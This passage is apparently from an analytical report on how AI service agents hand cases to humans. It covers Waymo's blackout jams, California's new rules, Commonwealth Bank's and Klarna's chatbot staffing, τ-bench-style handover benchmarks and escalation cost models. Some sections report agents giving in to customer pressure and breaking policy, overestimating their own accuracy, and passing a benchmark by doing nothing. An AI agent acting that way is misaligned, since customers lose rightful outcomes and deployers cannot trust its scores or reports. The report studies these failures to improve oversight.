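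In the end the mayor, Daniel Lurie, phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road. He had also intervened in an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers called the hotline five times that day and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting effective help. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text, a way of escalating that few people have.

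The robotaxis were only part of the disruption that day. Most emergency calls had nothing to do with them, trains and light rail also had to cut services, and the transport agency concedes that it can't fully separate the robotaxis' effects from those of the blackout. But the agency counted 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks this is an undercount because its staff were too busy to file reports.

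### Explanations for the backlog

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told reporters that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. He also said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems.

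Waymo's timeline partly answers that criticism. By its account, the cars had no notable difficulty with dark traffic lights until about 5 p.m., and it suspended the service 55 minutes later. But Waymo's facilities had lost power two hours before the surge, and by then one of its cars had already been in the way at the substation. Those events were reason enough to prepare for a suspension, even if they did not justify ordering one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, was more critical, telling Axios that "this is not an edge case" because California often loses power.

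Before Waymo had explained the jams, Bryant Walker Smith considered several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the assistants' advice, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. When requests exceed capacity, a person or system must sort, assign and reassign them, and doing this poorly can make delays keep growing beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

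Photographs from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith suggests that such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car independently, because it may have to free some cars before others can move.

Waymo's explanation supports the overload theory, but poor connectivity may also have contributed. In a statement carried by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson said the outage's effect on local connectivity had also delayed confirmations. Waymo's January account of the backlog mentions only the volume of requests. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because extra assistants can't help a car that has no signal.

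### How ten assistants fall behind

A simple calculation shows how quickly a queue like this can become unmanageable. The figures are invented because Waymo's accounts of the blackout don't include the number of requests or the number of assistants on duty.

If 1,000 cars each send a request for help once every two hours, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, the 500 requests an hour add up to about 250 minutes of work. That keeps about four assistants busy, so a company with ten would seem to have plenty.

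Then the lights go out, and each car sends a request every five minutes. Now 200 requests arrive each minute, but the ten assistants can clear only 20, so the backlog at first grows by 180 a minute. The company would need 100 assistants to keep up.

The backlog grows more slowly after that, because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. If w cars are waiting, the other 1,000 − w are still driving, and the backlog changes each minute by

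(1,000 − w)/5 − 20.

This reaches zero when w is 900. At that point 900 cars are standing still and each waits about 45 minutes for an answer. Solving the equation gives w = 900(1 − e^(−t/5)) after t minutes:

| Minutes after the lights fail | Cars waiting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 163 |
| 5 | 569 |
| 10 | 778 |
| 20 | 884 |

The real surge was probably gentler, since most of Waymo's cars seem to have got through most junctions without much delay. But in the calculation, more than three quarters of the imaginary fleet is stuck after ten minutes, so a company probably can't rely on managers to notice the problem, meet and decide to suspend the service in time.

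Doubling the number of assistants from ten to 20 would still leave 800 cars waiting for about 20 minutes each. Having the cars request confirmation less often would help much more. If they could cross nine out of ten dark junctions without it, requests would fall to 20 a minute, which the original ten assistants could just about handle.

### A safe action that needs no human

Normally, cars run into difficulties at different times, so a few assistants can serve a large fleet. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once and reduces the help available. In San Francisco, it disrupted mobile networks and cut power at Waymo's facilities. The city's emergency operators received 3,978 calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day, and the fire department had 58% more calls than usual over 24 hours. Firefighters who might otherwise have pushed a car aside had to rescue people from lifts.

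An agent that serves the public therefore needs something safe to do when nobody answers. Self-driving car engineers call this a minimal risk condition. California's rules define it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard, because a car that has stopped in a traffic lane may seem to qualify. Under the industry's levels of automation, a level 4 car has to reach safety by itself, while a level 3 car may rely on a person who is ready to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that waits for remote help in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't stop.

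A robotaxi can't always pull over and park in a traffic jam, though that is the obvious safe action. Crossing the junction without confirmation could be worse than waiting, since a wrong guess might kill someone, so Waymo had good reason to be cautious. But the company seems to have judged safety mostly at the level of the single car. Whether an action is safe depends on how many other agents are likely to take it at the same moment. If 50 cars wait at a junction, they can close a street to ambulances, even though waiting would be careful for any one of them alone.

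The online shop's refund agent has an easier task. If no clerk is available, it can record the claim, give the customer a dated receipt and confirm that her claim counts as made within the deadline. She has to wait longer but doesn't lose any rights. This works as well for 5,000 customers as for one, provided the system that stores the claims doesn't depend on the model.

Switching an agent off doesn't solve the problem by itself either. The city received the most reports about stalled cars in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service, because the cars were still on the streets. Waymo directed the cars to park where they could and brought them back to its depots in waves. A deployer therefore needs one plan for refusing new work and another for handling what the agent has already started.

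### What Waymo changed

Waymo reported two changes in January 2026. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. By the arithmetic above, the second change is worth more than a large increase in staff, but it is specific to blackouts. An earthquake, a flood or a failed mobile network would lead to different requests, which the cars might also send all at once.

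The company has also described round-the-clock incident managers, more than 100 experts on call and a new tool that lets support staff arrange another Waymo when a trip is interrupted. The tool is useful if one car breaks down, but in a blackout the replacement would come from the same fleet and encounter the same unlit traffic lights, so passengers would need another way to finish their trip.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that San Francisco's supervisors were not satisfied at the hearing on 2 March. But city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on police and firefighters to move its disabled cars. Smith calls this help a public subsidy to the industry.

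### What California now requires

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the CPUC regulates the paid passenger service. On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules, summarised in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It had proposed an overhaul eight months before the blackout, in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), so the blackout didn't prompt the new rules.

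Since 1 July 2026, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required companies running commercial services to certify that they answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on the road. The 53-minute hold of December 2025 would not have met this requirement. The person who answers must know the car's situation, so an answering machine or a switchboard would not be enough. Staff must also be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it or move it as the official directs.

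Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must send the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. On the evening of the blackout, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. about a fire, and a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew on its way there. Under the new rules, a car that is stuck behind another car or has lost its connection could still block a crew even if the company sent the instruction on time. The DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars stay in the area, which should at least give companies a reason to prepare.

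The rules on remote staff are less exact. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets standards for remote assistants that also apply to commercial services. An assistant must have a driving licence and be trained for each type of request they handle. The company must describe how it works out how many assistants it needs at any given time, but the section sets no minimum number or ratio.

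This is reasonable because the right number depends on how often the cars request help, and a fixed ratio could reward a company whose cars request it constantly. But a company could comply with a careful forecast for an ordinary Saturday. The description would be more useful if it had to cover a specified bad day, such as one when a third of a city's traffic lights fail and some assistants can't connect. Companies must also tell the DMV how they test their incident plans and what their cars do if the communication link fails, and both disclosures would be good places to require such a scenario.

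The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has moved more slowly. At its conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the total three weeks later, but the city still lacks the location and duration of each stop, which it would need to plan. In April, according to a later CPUC document, the commissioner in charge of its driverless-car rules raised the question of what further safety protocols and reporting the CPUC should adopt.

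Despite the blackout, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion to more of northern and southern California on 14 August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing San Francisco as an example. The commission's staff replied that driving safety was the DMV's responsibility and that general policy belonged in the rulemaking. They did ask Waymo how it protects riders in major disruptions. They found its description of its response teams and messages to riders "responsive", but the decision mentions no drills or staffing figures.

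The expansion had strong support, including from organisations of blind people, for whom a driverless car can mean independence, and from Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Those benefits are a good reason to allow robotaxis on the road before every emergency plan is perfect, but they don't weaken the case for testing the plans. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans in proportion to their fleets, practise them with the city and update them when they expand. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Koopman and Cummings also want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that its rulemaking needed to address.

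The city has the better argument. A few police officers can deal with ten stalled cars, but the number of officers doesn't grow when Waymo buys more cars. The city also observes that companies cooperate most readily while a permit decision is pending, so approving an expansion before testing the plan gives up the best chance to get it tested.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Waymo's assistants fell behind when demand surged, while Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, created a shortage by trying to cut its staff. In July 2025 it announced that 45 customer service jobs were redundant after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. According to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*, the bank believed that AI had reduced its calls by about 2,000 a week.

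The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that the bank's employees instead saw calls increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and had told team leaders to answer phones. The union, which said the bank refused to be open about its call numbers, took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank gave in and confirmed to Information Age that its decision about the 45 jobs had been incorrect. The Market Online reported that the bank had admitted to the tribunal that its assessment was flawed, and that calls had risen when they were supposed to fall. The bank apologised and let the affected staff choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role and leaving.

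The union had an obvious interest in this account, but overtime and team leaders answering phones are hard to explain if the bank had too many staff. This doesn't prove that the voice bot was bad. Calls may have risen for unrelated reasons, and they might have risen further without the bot. The bank mistakenly treated an estimated saving as spare capacity it already had.

Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. If the 45 employees each worked 37.5 hours a week, they supplied nearly 1,700 hours between them. Each avoided call would have had to take about 50 minutes of staff time to make them all unnecessary. The bank may have counted other savings as well.

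Call counts also tend to overstate how much work a bot does, because bots take over the easy calls first. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 calls a week: 6,000 simple ones that take three minutes each and 4,000 difficult ones that take 12. A bot that handles every simple call takes 60% of the calls but only 27% of the work. If a manager then cuts 60% of the staff, team leaders will soon have to answer phones. The remaining staff also lose their easy calls, so their day becomes harder.

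### What Klarna's figures show

It is only partly true, though often said, that Klarna, the Swedish payments company, replaced its people with AI and regretted it. In February 2024 it reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, with an average resolution time of under two minutes. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost. In remarks relayed by Fortune (2025), he said the result was "lower quality" and that Klarna would now invest in human support.

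But Klarna had never removed its human support. heise online's *After AI offensive* pointed out that several thousand human agents still worked for it. By Klarna's own figures, people must have handled more than a million chats in the assistant's first month. The new plan was to test a workforce that would log in remotely, which Siemiatkowski compared to Uber. These workers might one day replace the outsourced agents. The company told Fortune that it was "very much still AI-first".

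Klarna continued to expand its use of the AI while putting some money back into people. In May 2025, it told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, that response times had improved by 82% since its launch and that repeat issues had dropped by 25%. By November, Klarna said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at the beginning of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to Global Payroll Association's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

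These are the company's own numbers, but it's quite believable that most customers got help faster. A bot can answer thousands of people at once, and someone who only wants to know when a payment is due has little reason to wait for a person. Commonwealth Bank likewise said, in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025), that its technology was making it easier and faster for customers to get help. The drop in repeat issues is better evidence than speed, since customers who get a fast wrong answer usually come back.

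The figures are a poor guide to how the minority with difficult problems fared, because the average wait can fall while theirs grows. For example, suppose 100 customers each used to wait ten minutes. If 70 now have no wait and the other 30 wait 15 minutes, the average falls to 4.5 minutes. Siemiatkowski's remark about quality and Klarna's statistics can therefore both be right. Telling whether human support had got worse would require the waiting times and outcomes of the people who asked for it, which Klarna didn't include in these figures.

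### Staff as a fallback

When a company cuts its staff because an agent has taken over their work, it also loses its most versatile backup. The loss doesn't show while the agent is running. Suppose a call centre gets 1,000 calls an hour and each takes six minutes, which keeps 100 people busy. A bot then settles 600 of the calls, and the company keeps 50 people for the other 400. On a normal day this is more than enough, because only 40 of them are busy at any time.

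If the bot fails for three hours, all 1,000 calls an hour go to the 50 people, who can take 500. By the end, 1,500 callers are waiting. Once the bot returns, it may quickly settle the 900 simple cases among them, but the other 600 need staff, who can take only 100 extra calls an hour. Clearing those calls takes another six hours, so the disruption lasts nine hours in total for customers with the hardest problems.

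No company will pay 50 people to sit idle in case the bot fails, and it would be silly to require it, but there are cheaper reserves. Commonwealth Bank's team leaders could answer phones because they knew the work, and other companies could move call staff to different jobs but keep them trained to answer phones on bad days. Callbacks spread the load over the following days. Urgent callers, such as people whose bank cards have just been stolen, can have a separate line with its own staff, so that they don't wait behind people asking about opening hours. Waymo's hotline shows why that line needs its own staff as well as its own number.

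How many staff a company can safely cut therefore depends on the worst day it has promised to handle and how long it would take to bring people back. Former employees find other jobs and forget the procedures, which also change in the meantime. If the bot has answered every simple question for two years, new staff won't have learned to answer them.

Siemiatkowski has made a promise that depends on this capacity. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he said Klarna must be clear to its customers that there will "be always a human if you want". The flexible workforce it is testing could help Klarna keep that promise, because people at home can start work faster than a company can hire. But if they choose their own hours, as Uber drivers do, Klarna can't be sure how many will log in during an outage until it tries calling them all in at once.

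## Tests of whether agents hand over at the right moment

Even a company with plenty of staff depends on its agent to send them the right cases. If the agent passes on too few, wrong decisions stand, and if it passes on too many, staff have less time for the cases that need them. Developers mostly test this in simulation. The best-known test is τ-bench (tau-bench), released in June 2024 by Sierra, which builds customer service agents.

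### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets up two imaginary businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The agent can reach the database only through 15 tools. Seven change records, for example by cancelling an order or registering a return. Most of the others look things up, and one transfers the customer to a human.

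A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. In one task, the customer is "in debt and sad today, but very brief" and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The instructions are detailed enough that only one outcome is correct.

The agent also gets a written company policy, which requires it to check who the customer is, get a clear yes before changing anything, refuse requests that break the rules, and transfer the customer only if its tools can't handle the request. Refusing and transferring are easy to confuse. At the airline, the agent must transfer a passenger who has flown part of a trip and wants to cancel the rest. But it must refuse a passenger who wants to change the number of people on a booking, because under the policy a human couldn't do that either.

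When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct result and checks whether the agent gave the customer any required information, such as the amount saved. The agent passes only if both are right. This method is quick and objective, but Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could register a return without asking for the customer's consent and still pass.

They also introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over all tasks. If it succeeds in c of n recorded runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

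C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, four runs contain six possible pairs. If three of the runs succeeded, both runs succeeded in three of those pairs, so pass^2 is 50%.

An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt gets eight in a row right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has the same 90% average, but its pass^8 is 90%. The refund shop would much prefer an agent that always fails on the same kind of claim, because it can send those claims straight to a clerk. The erratic agent would treat customers with identical claims differently, and the shop couldn't tell in advance which claims to send to a clerk.

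### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

In 2024, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on the shop's tasks was below 25%. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from its instructions, its score on the shop's tasks fell by only about four points, so it had mostly been relying on common sense. Its score on the airline's tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, fell by about two thirds.

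Those results are now out of date. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company where the customer also has tools, so the agent has to talk them through repairs on their own phone. By mid-2026, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, leading models routinely solved more than 80% of the tasks in the shop, airline and telecom tests. Sierra reports that the best voice agent went from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents.

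*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much harder test, set in a bank, that gives agents 698 internal documents to search. An average task requires information from about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls, and agents learn about some of their tools only by reading the documents. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so an agent that files the dispute first fails.

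| Date | Best model in the bank test | One attempt | All of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Start of December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | not reported |

The first two rows are Sierra's figures and the last is from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. The agents had different search tools, which may explain part of the improvement. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best model solved only 40%, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty.

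The mid-2026 figures are more encouraging for handover than they look, because GPT-5.5's failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. It succeeded four times in a row 20.6% of the time, compared with the 2% expected if it had a 37.4% chance of success on every task. A bank that finds out which tasks it tends to fail can route them to staff.

Sierra also found that when customers became more frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the documents again for the right escalation procedure, while weaker models kept to their original plan. Handing over well therefore depends partly on looking up the company's rule at the right time, and models seem to be getting better at this.

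Wider office work is still difficult for agents. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the bank test in its main index with 657 workflows in finance, sales, support and other departments. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of the workflows.

### Why a high score can hide bad transfers

τ-bench has a transfer tool, but its original scoring is poor at detecting bad transfers because a transfer doesn't change the database. If a passenger wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse. If it transfers the passenger instead, the database is still correct and the agent passes. It would also pass if it refused a passenger it should have transferred, as long as the task didn't require particular information in the reply.

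*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that this scoring is generous enough for an agent that does nothing to pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks in 2024, slightly fewer than the agent that does nothing.

Other researchers found flaws in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, and Sierra has since included corrections in a new release, τ³-bench. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the test to Japanese, reports that some tasks are still unsolvable or have more than one right answer.

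Using a language model as the judge can cause the opposite problem. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) describes telecom conversations in which the agent correctly identified a locked SIM card as the cause and transferred the customer because it couldn't unlock the card itself. The judge often counted this as a failure simply because the agent had transferred the customer. Harder tasks need more transfers, so the error mostly affects them. A developer who uses these scores to choose an agent will favour agents that don't transfer customers even when they should.

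Whether a transfer is a mistake can depend on the deployer's policy. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), an angry customer demands compensation for flights that, according to the airline's records, landed successfully. The customer asks for a supervisor and the agent gives in. *XYEval* treats this as a surrender, and under the airline's policy it is one. But Klarna's chief executive has promised customers a human whenever they want one, which would make the same transfer correct. The deployer has to decide which rule applies before anyone can test whether the agent follows it. There is a good case for Klarna's rule, since a customer who doubts a refusal can't check the records.

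Pressure can also make an agent break rules when it should refuse or transfer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) measured how often each agent gave in on 13 airline tasks where the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. An agent that does well on the test as a whole may still fail with real customers if they push more often than the simulated ones.

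τ-bench covers escalation but not handoff, because nobody answers after the transfer. It also doesn't reward good timing, so a transfer after 20 useless messages gets the same score as one after two.

### Consistency and rephrased requests

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its method from aviation and nuclear safety, where engineers measure how a system fails as well as how often. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 airline tasks without known errors and on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

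The consistency score for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A success rate of 90% gives 0.64. Princeton HAL's online results table, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, shows that a more accurate agent isn't necessarily more consistent. One agent solved 80.8% of the tasks with a consistency of 0.65, while another solved only 32.1% with a consistency of 0.69.

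The agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many were more sensitive to wording. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" could lead to different results. This is a problem for a public service because customers rarely describe the same issue in the same words.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. This fits GAIA, where reliability hardly improved, better than the airline, where it improved moderately. The newest models they tested also predate those of autumn 2026. They recommend minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial phase, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) would add recoverability for agents that act on the outside world. For the refund shop, this would include whether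 a clerk can still undo the agent's actions.

### The cost of a person and the cost of an error

Whether a handover is worthwhile depends on four quantities. The agent gets the case wrong with probability p and a person gets it wrong with probability q. An error costs L, and the person's time costs c. If the agent decides alone, the expected cost is pL. If it hands over, the expected cost is c + qL. So it should hand over when

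(p − q)L > c.

Suppose that wrongly refusing the customer with the coffee grinder costs €200, counting her €140 and the hours she spends disputing the decision, and that a clerk's time costs €6. If clerks never make mistakes, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of error is above 3% (6/200). If clerks get 2% of cases wrong, the threshold rises to 5%. If clerks would be wrong at least as often as the agent, these costs give no reason to hand over.

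The threshold falls as the possible loss rises. It would be 30% for a €20 error and 0.3% for a €2,000 error. A single confidence setting for all cases is simpler to configure, but it would send too many small claims to clerks and too few large ones. A staff shortage raises c, because each transfer then delays someone else.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for the case where the person is always right. In their version, the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, or 97% in the example. They prove that only this threshold minimizes expected cost, but the proof assumes that the agent knows its own chance of being right.

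### When the agent misjudges its chance of error

If the refund agent estimates its chance of error at 2% when it is really 10%, it keeps the case at an expected loss of €20, when handing it to a clerk would have cost €6. If it instead estimates 10% when the truth is 1%, it pays €6 to avoid an expected loss of €2. Overconfidence can do far more damage here, because an unnecessary transfer wastes at most €6, while keeping a case that is certain to go wrong costs €194 more than transferring it.

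DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with any systematic bias in the estimate. They then tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most tests, they gave the model a hint with a stated accuracy, for instance that lenders had approved 91% of applicants like this one.

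The models had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases when its accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so even at 91%. Size and model family didn't predict the threshold. A shop that changes its model could therefore see its transfers multiply or nearly stop, even with the same instructions.

Without the hints, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the model and task combinations. Averages could hide larger errors in particular groups of decisions. GPT-5-mini's estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one group of loan decisions and overestimated it by 27 in one group of moderation decisions.

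Instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% correct choices when it was told that an error cost four times as much as escalating and was given longer to reason. A small Qwen model trained to write out the cost calculation reached almost 100%, even on a type of decision it hadn't seen in training. Without hints supplying the numbers for that calculation, its accuracy fell to about 84% because it made them up. A refund agent rarely gets a reliable figure for its chance of error on a given case. The models were also small or are now old, so their thresholds are weak evidence about today's best agents.

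Good calibration is necessary, but it isn't enough. An agent is calibrated if it is right in 96% of the cases where it reports 96% confidence. Suppose the refund agent is wrong in 4% of all cases and reports 96% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but with a 3% threshold it would hand over everything. Now suppose it can tell that nine tenths of its cases have a 1% risk and the rest a 31% risk. The overall error rate is still 4%, but the costs are very different:

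| What the agent does | Average cost per case |
|---|---|
| Decides every case | €8.00 |
| Hands over every case | €6.00 |
| Hands over only the risky tenth | €2.40 |

Researchers call this ability to tell likely successes from likely failures "discrimination". Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. They asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing the task. These ratings are useful for deciding which cases a clerk should review, but they may come too late if the agent has already paid the wrong person.

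An agent can instead estimate the risk as it works. *Time to Transfer* (2020) trained a system to monitor a chatbot's conversations and predict when a human should take over, counting a slightly early handover as acceptable. The wider field, learning to defer, covers systems that learn to pass some cases to an expert. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the choice as a stopping problem, where a small model updates its estimated chance of success as it writes and stops when continuing would cost more than handing over. In a coding experiment, this worked better than checking the finished answer at the same cost. The expert in that experiment was a larger model, but Shaikh's main theoretical result also applies to handovers to clerks. It shows that the excess cost depends on calibration and that confident errors do the most harm.

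### When someone else bears the loss

The rule also fails if the deployer leaves out losses that fall on other people. In the model by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the same person pays for checking and bears the losses from errors. The refund shop pays the clerk, but the customer loses the money when there is an error.

If only one wrongly refused customer in ten complains successfully, and the shop then pays the full €200, a wrong refusal costs the shop €20 on average. Its threshold for handing a claim to the clerk therefore rises from a 3% chance of error to 30%. An agent that minimises the shop's costs will then decide a claim itself even when the chance of error is 25%. The shop saves the clerk's €6 and expects to pay €5 in compensation, while customers bear an expected loss of €45.

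The shop bears the full loss from errors in the customer's favour, unlike the loss from wrongful refusals. A deployer that considers only its own costs will therefore have clerks check doubtful payments but let the agent issue doubtful refusals alone. This can happen unintentionally if the developers tune the agent on the company's accounts, where a wrongful refusal looks like a saving. Outsiders have even less protection, because the shop may lose nothing if the agent wrongly accuses a neighbour of stealing a parcel.

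The shop should therefore set L at the full loss, whoever bears it. L is harder to measure than c, which *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly pay. A missed rent payment or a week of worry can't be calculated so simply, but even a rough estimate would be better than counting these losses as zero.

### Counting missed and needless transfers

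An agent can fail to hand over a case that needs a person, or hand over one that doesn't. A single accuracy figure treats these errors as equal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refund cases need a clerk, and the agent gets all 50 wrong if it keeps them. The costs are €200 for an error and €6 for a transfer, as before:

| | Never transfers | Transfers 135 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed transfers | 50 | 10 |
| Needless transfers | 0 | 95 |
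| Correct choices | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| Total cost | €10,000 | €2,810 |

The agent that never calls anyone has the better accuracy and costs more than three times as much.

*LLM Performance Predictors* avoids this problem by counting the two kinds of error separately and giving each its own penalty. The penalty for trusting a wrong decision reflects the harm from the error, and the penalty for escalating a correct one reflects the needless review. *SCOPE*'s check of customer service agents also separately judges whether the whole conversation warranted escalation and whether the agent's last reply provided it, but it then combines the two answers into a single verdict of correct or incorrect. A shop that used the check would benefit from keeping both answers.

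Missed transfers are harder to count in live service than needless ones. Clerks see every needless transfer, but a missed one looks like any other closed case. The shop can find missed transfers only by having people review a sample of the cases the agent kept. Without that review, managers will hear mainly about needless transfers and may keep raising the threshold for handing over.

### Experiments with real customers

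Evidence from real customers is worth much more than evidence from simulated ones, because simulated customers don't hang up in disgust or come back a week later. In the Taobao experiment, Wang and colleagues found that a person took over in 65% of the 11,069 chats that the agent had started under supervision, even though Alibaba had chosen these chats as standard enough for the agent.

The researchers compared each chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the beginning:

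| Who or what triggered the takeover | Share of chats | Length of chat | Repeat contact within a week | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System, problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| System, customer already frustrated | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker, on own judgement | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.86 |

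Takeovers for frustration came late in the chat and the others much earlier, and Wang and colleagues think this timing explains most of the difference. Workers put in similar effort whether they stepped in themselves or the system called them to a technical problem, so when a takeover happened seems to matter more than who started it.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Alibaba randomly chose which workers would supervise the agent, but not when they would take over. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics, such as the type of issue and the customer's history, but they couldn't match on whether the customer would become angry. Everyone in the frustrated group did, by definition, while many in the comparison group stayed calm, which probably makes late takeover look more harmful than it is. Workers may also have stepped in early when they saw a good chance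 of success. Alibaba could settle the question by randomly varying how soon its system calls a worker.

Judging an agent only by its transfers would miss some problems, because ratings fell almost as much in chats that nobody took over as in the frustrated group. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to the agent's style of communication. If they are right, better writing might fix the problem more cheaply than calling in more people.

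The experiment also doesn't show how much it helps to pass on the history of a case, or how much harm it does to make customers repeat themselves. Alibaba assigned a worker to each chat from the start and didn't vary what that worker could see. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) approaches the question with a mathematical model of warm transfers, in which the person who has been helping the customer stays to introduce the case to a specialist, and cold transfers, in which the customer is sent on without an introduction. In the model, a warm transfer is always best for some problems and a cold transfer is always best for others. For problems in between, the choice depends on whether a specialist is free and whether new customers are waiting.

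Most of the case for cold transfers disappears when the first helper is an AI agent. Unlike a human, an agent can brief a clerk and serve other customers at the same time. The clerk still needs time to read the summary.

The agent should also hand over more often if it passes on the history, because the clerk then needs less time. If a clerk costs €30 an hour, the €6 in the example pays for 12 minutes. If the clerk spends four of those asking the customer for information she has already given the agent, a good summary would cut the cost to €4 and the threshold from 3% to 2%. The shop could test this by giving the agent's summary to clerks in a random half of transferred cases, then comparing how long the cases take, how many customers come back and how often a clerk contradicts something the agent promised.

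## Promises an agent makes or leaves half done: Air Canada and after

When a clerk contradicts something an agent promised, someone has to decide which statement the company must honor. The best-known ruling on this is from February 2024, when a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided a dispute over two airline tickets.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

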